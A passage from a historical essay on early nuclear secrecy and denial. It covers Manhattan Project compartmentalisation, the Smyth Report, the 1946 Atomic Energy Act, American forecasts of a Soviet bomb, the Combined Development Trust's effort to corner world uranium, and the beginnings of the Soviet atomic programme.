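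The main method was compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Managers divided the plant blueprints so that nobody could work out the purpose of the whole. They barred equipment suppliers from making and assembling an order in the same place, and split orders for raw materials among several firms. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 percent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Every employee, down to the construction workers, had signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, and censors read the mail at Los Alamos. Groves also wanted nothing in the press that might draw attention to any part of the project, according to a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025).

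The Manhattan Project had its own security service, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to watch suspects. They investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

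When security and speed conflicted, Groves usually chose speed. In July 1943 he ordered his staff to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, although a counterintelligence officer suspected him of links to the Communist Party. Groves had also planned to put the laboratory's scientists in uniform, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, but he gave way when Oppenheimer insisted that they had to be able to talk freely to one another inside the laboratory.

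Elsewhere in the project the compartments stayed, and scientists complained that they slowed the work. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that without compartments the Americans would have realised eighteen months earlier that they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The delay may have had a different cause. In 1941, before the army took over, the official in charge of uranium research received a British report on the feasibility of a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. By Ord's account, a physicist from the British project had to visit and tell them himself.

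The secrecy seems to have worked against Germany. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, examined the conversations of ten captured German scientists, which the British secretly recorded in August 1945. Several of them at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Earlier that year, German intelligence had sent technical questions to an agent in America who was under the FBI's control. The questions were about heavy-water reactors, while the Americans already had very large graphite reactors running. Wellerstein cautions that some of the ten scientists said little on the recordings. The Germans also had little reason to look for clues because they believed they were ahead of everyone else, so Groves's secrecy doesn't fully explain their ignorance.

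The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission and concluded that there must be a secret American programme. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. It is unclear whether the letter alone would have changed anything, since Soviet intelligence also obtained a British report that found an atomic bomb feasible.

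### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. It sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Groves had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to scatter after the war and start talking. Anyone could discuss what was in the Smyth Report, but people who revealed more risked prosecution.

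Smyth and the army's reviewers could include a fact if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, or if about fifteen people in a well-equipped college laboratory could have discovered it within a year. They left out most of the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and the construction of the weapon itself. But readers learned which methods of making fissile material had worked, and roughly how they worked.

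Groves thought the real secrets lay in technical details. His critics thought a rival would gain more from knowing which approaches to try, because it could avoid spending years on the wrong ones. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French bomb, called the information "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work". He still thought publishing it was wise on balance, because total silence would have led to leaks.

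Historians disagree about how much the report helped Moscow. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use because it mainly confirmed information that spies had already supplied. Michael Gordin, a historian of science, gives it more weight in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, describing it as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers whom the Soviet government drafted into the work.

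The two views are easier to reconcile given that the spy reports and the Smyth Report reached different readers. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, saw the spy reports but at first could not show them to his colleagues. Anyone could read the Smyth Report, and a Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies in Russian in early 1946. The Soviet translators also compared two American editions and noticed that the later one lacked a sentence about an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors, which showed them that the sentence was important.

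### The Atomic Energy Act and the British bomb

A year after publishing the Smyth Report, the United States adopted a secrecy law unlike any it had passed before. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) follows the change month by month. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill would have put atomic energy under civilian control with much less secrecy, as many scientists wanted. In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector, had exposed an atomic spy ring in Canada. Groves was not very worried about the ring, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. In April a Senate committee added strict secrecy rules to the bill. The House later required FBI checks on everyone with access to secret data and made death the maximum penalty for betraying it.

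Truman signed the bill in August as the Atomic Energy Act. It covered all "restricted data", which Congress defined to include all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power. The definition applied no matter who had produced the information, so in principle even the ideas of a physicist with no government job could be state secrets.

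Many people in government doubted that knowledge was the right thing to guard. In September 1945 Truman told his secretary of state that there was no "precious secret" for anyone to steal, and Churchill thought only the practical production methods needed protection. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the State Department argued that control of uranium would make secrecy unnecessary, because ore and plants are much harder to hide than facts. The government was already buying up uranium abroad, but few members of Congress knew about it, and the law Congress passed dealt mainly with information.

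Soviet spies had obtained the most valuable design information before the McMahon Act passed, so the Act came too late to keep it from Moscow. It did shut out Britain. During the war, the British had already found that the Americans used compartmentalisation as an excuse to withhold information. McMahon did not know how much Britain had contributed, or what the two governments had agreed about cooperating after the war, and he later said he would have written the law differently if he had.

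In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, partly because the Americans had stopped sharing atomic information. Britain tested it in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union tested its own. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and several knew a great deal about the weapon, yet they needed almost six years. A lack of secret data can explain only part of the delay. Britain was also short of money and had to build its own plants for fissile material, while Stalin gave the bomb priority over nearly everything else. The British case suggests that knowing how to design a bomb was not enough to build one quickly, and it shows that denial can push even a friendly country to build the technology itself.

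### How long insiders expected the monopoly to last

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of when the first Soviet bomb would appear. All but one of those listed here gave too late a date.

| Forecaster | When | Time to a Soviet bomb | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
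| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | "a long time to come" | none given |
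| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | at least 4 years, possibly more than 20 | 1952 to after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | about 2 years at the earliest, probably 5 | mid-1950 or mid-1953 |

Vandenberg, the only person whose guess was too early, also settled on five years within six months. Oppenheimer called his own forecast "a bad guess" at a hearing in 1954.

The CIA had very little evidence about the Soviet atomic project, since it had no agents inside the Soviet Union. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to Truman, analysts admitted that they could not tell how far the project had got. They were extrapolating from American, British and Canadian experience. According to the CIA's own study of the episode, the agency last repeated its forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days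 before the Soviet test.

Gordin notes that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb, while less informed people came closer. Groves knew that the United States and its partners had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and most of the others did not. Having built the Pentagon, he also thought the hard part of the bomb was the industry behind it, and he doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could manage it. Many of the physicists thought the real secret was the physics, which they did not consider very difficult. They had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and respected them.

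Groves was right that the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry would slow the Soviet project more than the physics would. His mistake was to judge what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances, but Stalin could take whatever he needed from an impoverished population and strip factories from occupied countries. The physicists' estimates were closer, but partly by luck, since few of them had allowed for this either.

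Knowing atomic secrets was only loosely linked to error in forecasting a Soviet bomb. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, yet his estimate was among the shortest. Oppenheimer knew at least as much about the physics and was among the most sceptical. A forecaster's view of which part of the work was hardest probably mattered more than how many secrets he knew. Secrecy did harm the forecasts, however, by stopping people from comparing what they knew. Someone who had never heard about the uranium purchases could not take them into account, and Groves, who knew the most about Soviet spying, seems to have ignored it in his estimates.

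Gordin also objects that almost nobody specified what "having the bomb" meant. A forecast of five years might refer to understanding how a bomb works, a running reactor, a first test, a stockpile, or bombers able to reach American cities. So many people said five years that they seemed to agree, but their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted one another. The estimate also stayed at five years as time passed, so people who gave it in 1945 could give it again in 1947 and 1949. In the terms used for other technologies, some forecasters may have been predicting the first copy and others something closer to parity.

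The same vagueness helped the CIA defend itself. Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that a few weeks after the test the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said it had not been taken by surprise. Hillenkoetter put the error at only a "few months". That is roughly fair measured from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible, but the date it had called most probable, mid-1953, was almost four years off.

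### What the United States gained from its monopoly

For most of the period the American arsenal was tiny. The United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in mid-1949, just before the Soviet test. In 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them. The wartime organisation decayed in the year after the war, and the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission had to rebuild much of it after taking over in 1947. After Soviet spies were exposed in 1950, stricter vetting and tighter limits on sharing information between groups made it harder for the weapons laboratories to recruit the scientists they needed.

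American leaders first tried to replace the monopoly with a treaty. The State Department's advisers had proposed that a United Nations body take control of the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it, so that no country would have nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version that required the Soviet Union to accept full inspections and give up its veto over punishments for cheating. The United States would keep its bombs until it had proof that the Soviets were not building their own. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States disarm first and that each country then police itself. By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight.

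A softer offer probably would not have done better. In *Roundtable Review 15-11*, Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) discuss international control as an alternative to American secrecy, but Rindzevičiūtė thinks the Soviets were very unlikely to support it at that stage. According to The New York Review of Books' summary of Holloway's history, Stalin suspected that international control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent, and would have rejected the plan even if it had preserved his veto.

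The clearest test of the American atomic monopoly came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to the western half of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the western half of the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly had not prevented the blockade, and the airlift did more than any atomic threat to end it.

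One explanation for this lack of leverage is that the United States had enough bombs to damage the Soviet Union severely but too few to be sure of stopping its army. The *Harmon Report* (1949), a study by officers for the American military chiefs, called the bomb a major element of Allied strength. The officers expected an atomic attack to force the Soviet command to limit, postpone or abandon some campaigns, though they could not predict which. They also warned that it would provoke retaliation with every means available to the Soviets, and reactions that would hurt the Allies' own war aims. On this view, the United States held its monopoly when its arsenal was smallest, and a larger arsenal would have given it more leverage.

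The other explanation is political. According to Holloway, Stalin did not expect a war soon after 1945. He feared that the Americans would use the bomb to dictate the peace settlement, so he had good reason to appear unafraid of it. In public he said that atomic bombs could not decide a war, but privately he wanted his own as soon as possible. American leaders also did not want to use the bomb again in a dispute over roads and railways, and a threat to do so would have had little effect if nobody believed it, however many bombs they had.

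The secrecy of the stockpile's size weakens the military explanation a little, because American weakness could embolden Stalin only if he knew or guessed how few bombs there were. Later events also favour the political explanation. By mid-1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, yet Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South, and the Americans fought there for three years without using an atomic bomb. This is an imperfect test, because Stalin had his own bomb by then.

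The monopoly may still have had effects that are hard to see. Soviet forces harassed the airlift but did not try to shoot down its planes, and fear of the bomb may have been one reason. Many Western officials believed that the bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, but Holloway found no reference to plans for an unprovoked invasion in the Soviet documents he saw, so there may have been no invasion to deter.

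## The Combined Development Trust and the attempt to buy up the world's uranium

Groves tried to control the supply of uranium as well as keep the research secret. Any country that wanted a bomb needed uranium, whether to enrich it or to make plutonium from it, and in 1943 geologists knew of only a handful of rich deposits. If the United States and Britain bought the output of all of them, a rival that worked out the physics would still have no fuel for a reactor. In 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the uranium.

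### The Trust and its money

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Trust's founding agreement on 13 June 1944. The Trust's job was to gain control of uranium and thorium outside American or British rule. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, which can also fuel a bomb. Groves chaired the Trust, and Roger Makins, a British diplomat, later served as his deputy. They answered to the Combined Policy Committee, the group of American, British and Canadian officials who oversaw the joint atomic work.

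The United States paid half of the Trust's costs, and Britain and Canada paid the rest. Groves kept the American half away from Congress. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the Manhattan Project transferred tens of millions of dollars to his personal bank account, which he used to buy ore and secretly survey the world's deposits.

In early 1947 officials still called the Trust the "Insecticide" committee, and Congress still had no official account of it. David Lilienthal, about to become the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Makins that the new atomic law required the commissioners to disclose the Trust, as he recorded in his *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal)*. Lilienthal and his colleagues suggested that the governments might treat their wartime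 agreements as over and sign a new one on raw materials that Congress could see.

The partners also had to divide the ore. In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee gave the United States all the ore the Trust received until the war ended. The British pointed out that this left them with no reserve. In 1946 they proposed splitting equally all the ore received since Japan's defeat, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*.

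### The Murray Hill survey

To buy up the world's uranium, Groves first had to find out where it was. In 1943 he gave the job to Union Carbide, a chemical company already working for the Manhattan Project. It created a subsidiary, the Union Mines Development Corporation, which posed as an international mining firm interested in tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium. The army supervised it from an office in New York, and the survey took its code name, Murray Hill, from that office. The government covered the subsidiary's costs but paid it no profit.

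*Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth, 1997) describes how the search for uranium worked. One division searched about 67,000 volumes, more than half of them in foreign languages, for recorded occurrences of uranium. Another sent geologists to more than 20 foreign countries and 36 American states. A third developed portable Geiger counters and a better chemical test for uranium, and a fourth looked for ways to extract it from low-grade ores.

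The geologists classified their reports as secret but still could not use the word "uranium" in them. They wrote "SOQ" for uranium oxide and "S-37" for uranium minerals. The lieutenant who ran the army's office in Colorado learned what the uranium was for only after the bombing of Japan.

The survey covered the old geological literature thoroughly, but that literature was bound to make uranium look rarer than it was. Before 1939, few people had any reason to look for uranium. Miners dug the ore for its radium, and the uranium was mostly waste.

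### The deals

The Trust's main target was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, the richest uranium mine known. On 26 September 1944, soon after the Allies freed Brussels, Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the American ambassador in London the terms that Belgium, Britain and the United States had agreed (*The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*, 1944). The mine's owner would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide, and the Allies would supply what it needed to reopen the mine. The United States and Britain would have first refusal on all uranium and thorium from the Congo for the life of the contract and ten years afterwards. Belgium could keep some for research and industry, but would need American and British consent to use it for energy. In return, Belgium would have a share in any commercial atomic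 power that came from its ore.

By the end of 1945 the Trust had signed two more contracts for Congo ore. The sellers wanted a gold clause, which would protect the price if the currency lost value. American law did not allow one, so Britain accepted the clause for its half and the United States paid a 15 percent premium on the other half. Groves hoped to have the Congo deposits worked out within ten years, so that no later Belgian government could sell the ore to someone else.

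The Manhattan Project had begun buying Congo ore before the Trust existed. Chenoweth gives its total purchases up to the start of 1947, converted here into metric tons of oxide:

| Source | Oxide (tons) | Share | Average price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkolobwe, Belgian Congo | 6,335 | 74% | $1.39 |
| Colorado Plateau, United States | 1,224 | 14% | $0.77 |
| Eldorado mine, Canada | 1,031 | 12% | $2.23 |
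| Total | 8,590 | | |

According to the National Park Service, the project arguably could not have made the bombs dropped on Japan without the Congo ore. The Colorado uranium was the cheapest of the three sources and came mostly from waste heaps at mills that had been processing the same rock for vanadium, a metal used to harden steel.

The other deals secured little or no ore and were mainly meant to keep it from others. Brazil agreed in July 1945 to let the Americans control its monazite, a sand that contains thorium, and the Dutch government promised to keep its uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. In Travancore, a princely state in southern India, the British were still negotiating at the end of the year, but they had already stopped monazite mining and controlled its export. In Portugal, the Trust was buying deposits that Groves thought large enough to support extensive experiments.

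In 1945 the Americans and British tried to secure a claim on the uranium in Sweden's shales. The Swedish government refused, though it was willing to keep exports under its own control.

### Groves's letter of 3 December 1945

At the end of 1945 Groves summarised the results of the survey in a letter to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war and chair of the Combined Policy Committee. The letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945), gave four different shares for the "Trust group of nations". It is the source of a much broader claim, often repeated by historians and in the museum's profile, that the Trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium. The group must have included the Congo, because no group without it could have come near 97 percent.

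| What Groves counted | Trust group's share | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing it | 97% | not stated |
| Large deposits of lower grade, open to early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost were no object | 35% (United States and India) | Russia and Argentina |
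| Thorium | 65% (India and Brazil) | not stated |

The 97 percent covered only working mines and left out undeveloped deposits, however large. Groves's share fell as he looked further ahead and assumed that cost mattered less. In his longest-range estimate, Russia and Argentina together had almost two thirds of the uranium.

He thought only Russia and possibly Sweden could challenge the Trust in the near future. Russia's resources were far inferior, he wrote, and it probably could not use them unless "costs of production are completely disregarded". Argentina and Brazil might become challengers after ten years, but only if they industrialised on a scale that seemed improbable. Prospectors might also find uranium in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa, though he did not expect those places to have the industry to exploit it.

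Groves based these judgments on the assumption that an atomic programme needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Denial could work only if a rival's total supply stayed below a threshold like this, and 100 tons was about one percent of what the Manhattan Project had bought. A rival could therefore have enough even if the Trust held 97 percent of world output.

Groves said there was "no possibility" of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium, and warned that his figures were rough. He asked for the letter to be kept secret even from citizens of the Trust's own countries, who might try to profit from it.

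Groves told the committee that the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits everywhere, and asked it to restate that policy because many of its members were new. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Patterson saw no alternative until the powers had reached some wider arrangement, and the others agreed. This was odd, because Groves had just told them the goal was unattainable. His answers to their questions may have reassured them. He said there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the minutes also record that its low-grade deposits would need a revolution in extraction technique.

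### The Soviet shortage

Groves was right that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the shortage to the 1920s and 1930s, when the state had banned private prospecting and had little use for radioactive minerals itself. Soviet geologists had found only poor and scattered ores in Central Asia. The oldest mine, at Tiuia-Muiun in what is now Kyrgyzstan, shut in 1936 after miners struck groundwater. Geologists found a richer deposit at Taboshar, in Tajikistan, by testing a sample from a museum's rock collection and tracing it to its origin.

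By the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium. The government reopened the Taboshar mine during the war and searched for new deposits on a large scale in 1943 and 1944, but found none. In late 1944 the secret police took over the mines and brought in prisoners to work them. In spring 1945 they counted 430 tons of available ore. Ore from Tiuia-Muiun had contained between 0.14 and 4.52 percent uranium oxide. If the 430 tons were similar, they held between about 0.6 and 19 tons of uranium oxide.

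Moscow had also tried to buy uranium from the Americans. The House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Shipment of Atomic Material* (1950) includes State Department evidence that in spring 1943 American officials licensed the export of 1,420 pounds of uranium compounds and 25 pounds of metal to the Soviet Union. Groves had put secrecy ahead of resource denial, letting a Soviet order through because a refusal would have hinted at the American programme. He also hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The quantities were too small to matter.

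Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, reported that his laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The experimental reactor he started in Moscow in December 1946 needed 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium-producing reactor, in the Urals, took an initial load of 150 tons in 1948 (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*).

### The barrels at Neustadt

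The Soviet Union got this uranium from Germany. In May 1945 a team of secret police officers and physicists arrived in Berlin to look for German atomic scientists, equipment and uranium. One group found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at a plant in Oranienburg, north of the city, even though American bombers had hit the plant heavily.

Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, did not know this and went looking on their own. A bookkeeper at a factory in Berlin directed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The records there showed that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where it had gone. They had a manager of the company arrested. He refused to talk to them, but after a night with Soviet military counterintelligence he named a town, Neustadt. Germany had about twenty Neustadts, ten of them in the Soviet zone.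 The physicists found nothing in the first nine. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they searched the warehouse of a leather factory and saw only barrels of lead for tanning. The chief engineer then mentioned that another firm had stored some goods next to the lead. That firm's barrels held more than 100 tons of uranium oxide.

In 1946 Kurchatov put the total taken from Germany at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Uranium oxide is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so the total contained roughly 250 tons of metal, more than the 196 tons that the first two reactors needed. That was three times the working stock that Groves considered the minimum for an atomic programme, and it had reached the Soviet Union months before he wrote his letter.

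Some of the German uranium had originally come from the Belgian Congo. The Trust had a claim on whatever Shinkolobwe produced from 1944 onwards, but its contracts did not cover ore that had left the mine earlier. In April 1945 an American military team removed about 1,100 tons of Belgian ore from Stassfurt, which was to fall in the Soviet zone, but it missed the barrels at Neustadt.

After the war the Soviet Union controlled two rich mining districts, Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia and one in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The Curies had isolated radium from Joachimsthal ore, and by 1946 the mines there were supplying a uranium plant near Moscow. In Saxony the Soviets mined through a company they named Wismut, German for "bismuth". Mines inside the Soviet Union needed roads and other works before they could produce. According to the museum, supplies were enough to sustain industrial-scale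 production by 1948.

Filling a reactor for the first time was a bigger obstacle than keeping it supplied. American analysts based their estimates on Hanford, where two reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts used about 500 tons of uranium a year, and each ton yielded 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At that rate, the first Soviet production reactor, at 100 megawatts, would have used about 100 tons a year and made 20 to 40 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several Nagasaki-type bombs, which held about 6 kilograms. Each bomb would therefore have taken only 15 to 30 tons of uranium. But the reactor could not run until the Soviets had filled it, and the German uranium was enough for that.

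### Estimating Soviet uranium from calcium

The American and British governments could not see any of this directly. Their best clue was a shipment of calcium metal, which chemists can use to turn uranium compounds into the pure uranium metal that reactors need. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem for the Manhattan Project and then for the CIA, tells the story in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that his plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, was producing 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union.

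The analysts first checked whether the calcium might have an innocent use. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of the pure metal a month for radio tubes, and American industry used no more than 5 tons a year outside atomic work. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a high purity, with limits on impurities such as boron, which absorbs neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. Rail documents showed that carloads of calcium were going to Elektrostal, the town near Moscow that was also receiving ore from Joachimsthal. The British soon had an agent in the Bitterfeld plant who sent them monthly box-by-box lists of shipments.

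By mid-1949 the Soviets had stockpiled 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make about 1,500 tons of uranium metal. A separate estimate, based on what geologists believed the Soviets could mine, put their uranium at 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The two methods had conflicted from the start. In June 1947 the analysts thought the calcium pointed to two reactors as big as those at Hanford, but they did not believe the Soviets had the ore to run them, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. In fact, the reactor in Moscow had been working since Christmas 1946.

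Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. He wrote that nobody had considered that the estimate of Soviet ore might be too low. American officials had helped to create the scarcity, and they gave it too much weight when the evidence pointed the other way. But the geologists' figures did less harm to the forecasts than this suggests. The first Soviet production reactor was smaller than the analysts had assumed, and Lowenhaupt thinks the crucial error in their estimate of the earliest date for a Soviet test was believing that the experimental reactor had started in mid- to late 1947.

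The same intelligence led the Americans to cut off other supplies. Distillation at Bitterfeld needed vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel, so the American command in Germany stopped shipments of both to the Soviet zone. Washington had already blocked a large Soviet order for pumps in 1946. Lowenhaupt doubted that these measures slowed the Soviet programme much, if at all, but he was sure they had forced Soviet and East European industry to make a wider range of goods.

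In 1948 British and American officers went further and planned to have the agent at Bitterfeld spike the calcium with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well. The Americans sent the boron to London. Then the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year. Raw calcium would have required a larger dose, which the agent refused to add because he expected to be caught. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the officers gave up the plan and the boron went back into storage in America.

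### Why uranium stopped being scarce

At the end of the war, geologists thought that uranium was rare and lay mostly in a few rich deposits: Shinkolobwe, Joachimsthal and the Eldorado mine in northern Canada. Adamson (2017), in *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, shows how this view collapsed within about ten years. Once governments wanted uranium for its own sake, they paid people to look for it. The United States government, the only legal buyer in the country, subsidised prospecting, mining and milling, which set off a boom in the 1950s. American geologists found uranium in many more kinds of rock than they had expected.

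Chemists also made poorer ore worth mining. South Africa's gold fields contained traces of uranium, and in 1952 the country opened the world's first plant to concentrate uranium by ion exchange, which uses a resin to extract uranium from a solution. Seven years earlier, members of the Combined Policy Committee had heard that their rivals would need this sort of advance in extraction.

Smaller powers were also searching for uranium. France set up an atomic energy commission in October 1945, which spent almost half its budget over the first five years on prospecting and mining and found promising deposits in central France. In 1950 the Americans were still able to block a French deal to supply uranium to Norway, which would have given France access to Norwegian heavy water, a material used in some reactors. They persuaded the British to offer Norway a stock of Dutch uranium instead. France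 later found large deposits in Gabon and Niger.

By 1953 the Americans were looking for ore in Morocco through a joint company with the French. The company posed as an ordinary mining firm, much as Union Mines had done, but found nothing worth exploiting in almost three years and closed in 1955. Adamson suspects that towards the end its managers mostly wanted to confirm that Morocco had no easily mined uranium. By then the United States had changed its policy. President Eisenhower had proposed in December 1953 that the atomic powers share nuclear material for peaceful uses, and the government now wanted friendly countries to depend on American technology more than it wanted to keep uranium from them. According to Time, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that there was plenty of ore in sight and that within a few years the military could have as many bombs as it thought necessary.

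The Trust's strategy depended on the limited knowledge of uranium deposits in 1944, which the atomic race was bound to expand. Every purchase at a high price, including the Trust's own, gave prospectors a reason to look for uranium.

### How much delay denial caused

The best evidence of how much uranium mattered to the Soviet project is Khariton's report that Kurchatov believed the German uranium had saved it about a year. This was an opinion, not a calculation, and Khariton had some reason to remember the uranium as important because he had found much of it himself. But the estimate is plausible, because the Soviets had 7 tons of oxide and poor mines. Without the German uranium, they would have had to wait for uranium from Saxony and Joachimsthal to fill even the small reactor in Moscow.

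The Soviet Union escaped that year of delay, so it was not a delay that the Trust imposed. Even without the Trust, the Soviets would probably not have had the Congo's ore, because the Belgian government depended on the Western allies that had just liberated it, and the Americans needed nearly all the ore they could get. The Trust also had little to do with the Soviet shortage of 1943 and 1944, since it signed its first contract only in September 1944. Poor deposits, weak prospecting and a war that cut off most trade caused that shortage.

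After mid-1945 the Soviets had, on paper, enough uranium for their first two reactors, but they still had to purify it and learn to cast it as metal, so a lack of ore can explain only part of the three years it took them to start the reactor in the Urals. Mellor gives the shortage more weight, writing that it stalled the Soviet programme in the first few years after the war. Even if it did, the shortage was mainly due to the condition of the Soviet mines. The Trust's purchases could have mattered only if Moscow would otherwise have found a seller.

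The Trust probably delayed the first Soviet bomb by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all. Including the Americans' seizure of ore in Germany, the delay might have been as long as about a year, because the Soviets would otherwise have had a second, larger stock from the start. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on one man's reported judgment and on guesses about sales that nobody attempted. It is more certain that the Soviets were much quicker than Groves expected. He had told the Senate that they would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and they took four.

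Denial may have limited how many bombs the Soviets could build more than it delayed the first one. Each new production reactor needed its own first load of uranium and then a steady supply, and in the late 1940s the Soviets were still opening the mines to provide it. By the mid-1950s their reactors had a combined power of perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts, which at the Hanford rate would have used 700 to 800 tons of uranium a year. Much of the ore came from Czechoslovakia and East Germany, neither of which Groves had mentioned in his letter, and Mellor notes that the Soviet Union still depended on those deposits in the 1950s.

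## How the Soviet Union built its bomb: espionage and domestic effort

Soviet physicists understood much of the science behind the atomic bomb before they had the uranium or the political support to build one. In 1939 and 1940 Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published calculations of the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. In July 1940 three senior members of the Academy of Sciences wrote to the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were working feverishly on nuclear energy, and asked it to create a state reserve of uranium. The Academy set up a committee to coordinate research, but ministries showed little interest. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), a history that draws on Russian publications of the 1990s, reports that officials ignored two proposals that year for work on a bomb. One came from physicists in Kharkov, whose design, Khariton later concluded,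 had nothing to do with a real bomb. Most specialists thought any practical use of nuclear energy was at least 15 to 20 years away.

### From a wartime laboratory to an all-out programme

The German invasion of June 1941 stopped this research. Igor Kurchatov, the future head of the Soviet project, went to work on protecting warships from magnetic mines. That autumn a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a summary of the British study that had found a bomb feasible, but Stalin suspected a trick to draw scarce resources away from the war. He did not let nuclear research resume until September 1942, as Holloway notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2004), a review of a book by the industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov.

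The programme that followed was tiny. Kurchatov, who was 40, took charge of a new laboratory in Moscow in early 1943. A more eminent physicist, Abram Ioffe, had reportedly declined the job and recommended him. In April 1944 the laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Two months later the Manhattan Project reached its peak of about 125,000 workers. The Soviet laboratory was also poorly hidden. Ord tells of a physicist who got lost on his first visit and asked some children the way, and one of them told him it was "over the fence where they're making the atomic bomb".

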